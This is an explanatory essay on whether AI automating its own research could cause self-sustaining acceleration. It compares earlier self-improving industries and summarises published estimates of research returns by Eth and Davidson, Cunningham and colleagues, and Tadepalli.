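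| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone use | 1980–87 | 2-fold |
| Solar capacity | 2001–10 | 1.5-fold |
| Human genomes sequenced | 2008–15 | 3.3-fold |
| Training compute of notable AI models | 1952–2010 | 1.6-fold |
| Training compute of notable AI models | 2010–24 | 4- to 5-fold |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2023–25 | 2- to 3-fold |
| World's total AI computing capacity | 2026 estimate | 3.3-fold |

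The comparison shows only how fast AI's resources have built up, because training compute is an input, while phones, solar panels and genomes are things people used.

Growth in training compute doesn't explain why the best models began improving faster in 2024. Around 2010, training compute began doubling about three times as often, and it then kept roughly the same pace until at least 2024. Data after that are scarce.

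The change in 2010 may explain an earlier acceleration. Douglas and Verstyuk model AI research as

Y = cK^0.2 L^0.8

where Y is output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. They took the exponents from the share of research organisations' income that goes on pay, which is about 80%. If computing power doubles every two years and L stays the same, output doubles every ten years, which is how fast AI papers and patents grew. Their index of benchmark results doubled every two and a half to three years. The formula gives almost the same figure, two and a half years, if computing power doubles every six months, as training compute did after 2010. More computing could therefore account for much of the faster progress on benchmarks without any rise in research productivity. The agreement may be partly luck, though, because the index also rises when researchers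 invent new benchmarks.

### Industries that used their own products

A company has to keep paying for more researchers and computers, but a technology that does its own research might supply the extra effort itself. Some older technologies helped improve themselves.

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut the metal parts of other machines, including new machine tools. From about 1800, a lathe with an accurate screw could cut the screws for the next lathes. Machines came to do most of the metal shaping, but people still designed, fitted and assembled the machines. In a 1963 history of the American industry, Nathan Rosenberg attributed much of its progress to its customers. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars had similar problems in shaping metal, so toolmakers could sell a solution developed for one industry to the others. One milling machine of 1862, for example,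 began as a way to make drill bits for a musket factory. Rosenberg's history describes firms and inventions but doesn't measure a rate of improvement, so it can't show whether progress accelerated.

Steam engines helped supply their own fuel. From 1712 they pumped water out of coal mines, which let miners dig deeper. British coal output grew by about 1% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century and 2% a year in the second half, although canals and the growth of ironmaking also contributed. The engines took over the pumping, and later the lifting of coal to the surface, but miners still cut the coal by hand.

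The engines improved at a nearly constant rate. By commonly quoted estimates, they burned about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the 1730s, 18 in the 1770s and 3 in the 1840s. Their efficiency therefore rose 2.3% a year in the first period and 2.6% a year in the second. The most efficient engines of the 1840s worked in Cornwall, where tin and copper mines had to bring in coal by sea. Owners of coal mines had almost free fuel and little reason to want a better engine, so here the feedback weakened the incentive to improve engines.

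Over time, computers took over much more of chip design. Intel's engineers drew the layout of the company's first microprocessor by hand around 1970, when it had about 2,300 transistors. Programs now place and connect billions of transistors and simulate the chip before anyone makes it. Without these programs, progress would probably have stalled. Yet chip density grew fairly steadily, apart from the faster manufacturing cycle that began in the 1990s, and the industry still had to double its research effort about every ten years. Computers handled the growing detail in each chip, but people still had to work out how to manufacture smaller features.

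### When feedback outweighs diminishing returns

Economists often describe research with a formula like this:

improvement rate = c × S^a × A^(−b)

Here S is research effort, A is the technology's level and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology advances. Robin Hanson's square-root rule corresponds to a = 0.5.

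If the technology does all its own research, S grows in proportion to A. The improvement rate is then proportional to A^(a − b), so progress accelerates only if a is greater than b. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Suppose a = 1 and the first doubling takes a year. If b = 0.8, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take just under six years. If b = 1.2, each takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and ten take about twenty years.

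Problems get harder in both cases, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration. But the first case would reach an infinite level in less than eight years, which is impossible. Eventually, a must fall or b must rise.

We can estimate the ratio a/b from an industry's past, even if people did all the research. When the improvement rate is constant, the growth of S and the growth of A must balance:

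a/b = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S

Chip density grew by about 35% a year, continuously compounded, while research effort grew by about 6.8%, so a/b is about 5. Corn yields rose by roughly 2% a year while research effort grew by about 5%, so a/b is about 0.4.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects similar ratios for software, most of them estimated by Epoch AI. The last column of the table gives the formula's results with a = 1.

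| Technology | a/b | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if the technology did all its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear optimisation | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Learning video games from less data | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Satisfiability programs | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | 0.59 |
| Chip density | 5 | 0.57 |

The figures are rough. For image recognition, the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both acceleration and slowdown. The figure for algorithms in general compares the 28% improvement rate that Sherry and Thompson found for very large problems with the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson themselves place little weight on this figure.

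With a ratio of 5, chip progress would have accelerated dramatically if every doubling of density had also doubled the research effort. Research effort didn't grow that way because engineers had to do the research that computers couldn't. Chips' steady progress is therefore weak evidence that AI would progress steadily once it could replace its researchers.

### Three estimates for AI

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Their best guess for a/b is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the software figures because those leave out some gains, such as better ways of using a model after training and abilities that earlier models didn't have. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and automated researchers wouldn't. They conclude that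 a self-sustaining acceleration is fairly likely but far from certain.

Progress could be very fast even without a speed-up. Forethought gives an example in which a/b is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but AI software would still become about 30 times as good in under a year.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether acceleration is already self-sustaining, while people still do much of the work. They call acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing. Since research effort needn't yet grow in step with the technology, they multiply a/b by how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises with better algorithms, and by how much each extra point raises research effort. The product has to exceed 1 for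 acceleration to be self-sustaining.

They set a/b at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. The score rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times as efficient, so each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would have to get at least 15% more research done by switching to it.

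The actual gain seems to be smaller. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. The top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers was a doubling of productivity, which would be about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

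That conclusion could easily change with different inputs. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest point may be worth much more than the first. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those would be worth 17%, above the threshold. Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one of tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, a/b would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, below the average gain of 9%.

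Their model also shows how AI could speed up its own development, but only for a while. Suppose half the computing cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Making the first ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by only 45%, and further improvements to it can save at most another 5% of the original cost. From outside, this would look like the burst in DNA sequencing. So AI could be responsible for most of a speed-up, as METR thinks it is at Anthropic, even if the speed-up can't sustain itself.

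*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same basic formula but rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In the usual model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must be spread across more tasks. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of a/b, and progress keeps accelerating only if both exceed 1.

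Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is 1.07. The computing needed for a fixed level of performance fell about 2.5-fold a year while staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, and the estimate is the ratio of these rates in log units (0.92 / 0.86). The estimate for capability is 3.45. It uses METR's time horizons and assumes that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those of METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon would then let AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The capability estimate is weaker because test designers chose METR's tasks, and the lengths of those tasks may not match those of real research projects.

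Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree. The result for efficiency is clearer. It was the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations, so it is more likely to hold progress back.

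The efficiency estimate depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff. If effort instead tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume when they include computing, the ratio would fall from 1.07 to 0.84, and progress would slow.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If AI produced a thousand times as many ideas but the number of chips stayed the same, most would have to wait to be tested. Drug companies had a similar problem when they could screen more chemicals but still couldn't tell which ones would work in patients. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing used for experiments, which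 Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential obstacles to a self-sustaining acceleration.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before an experiment starts, and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better instructions for a finished model, need hardly any large experiments.

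Training a new model can take months, which might also limit the pace. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to save time. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model.

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from a study that retrained older kinds of language model with and without specific innovations. According to Tadepalli, the study accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as computing increases, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that help equally at any scale. If only the changes that help equally at any scale could continue on a fixed number of chips, efficiency would improve by about 9% a year, and Tadepalli's ratio would drop to about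 0.1.

That may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large amounts of computing because they expected to have more of it every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the current scale, though nobody knows how many of those remain to be found.

Past data can't easily separate the effects of research staff and computing, because the two grew together. An earlier attempt to do so using changes in their relative prices was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also propose the much cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice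 the computing, and with both.
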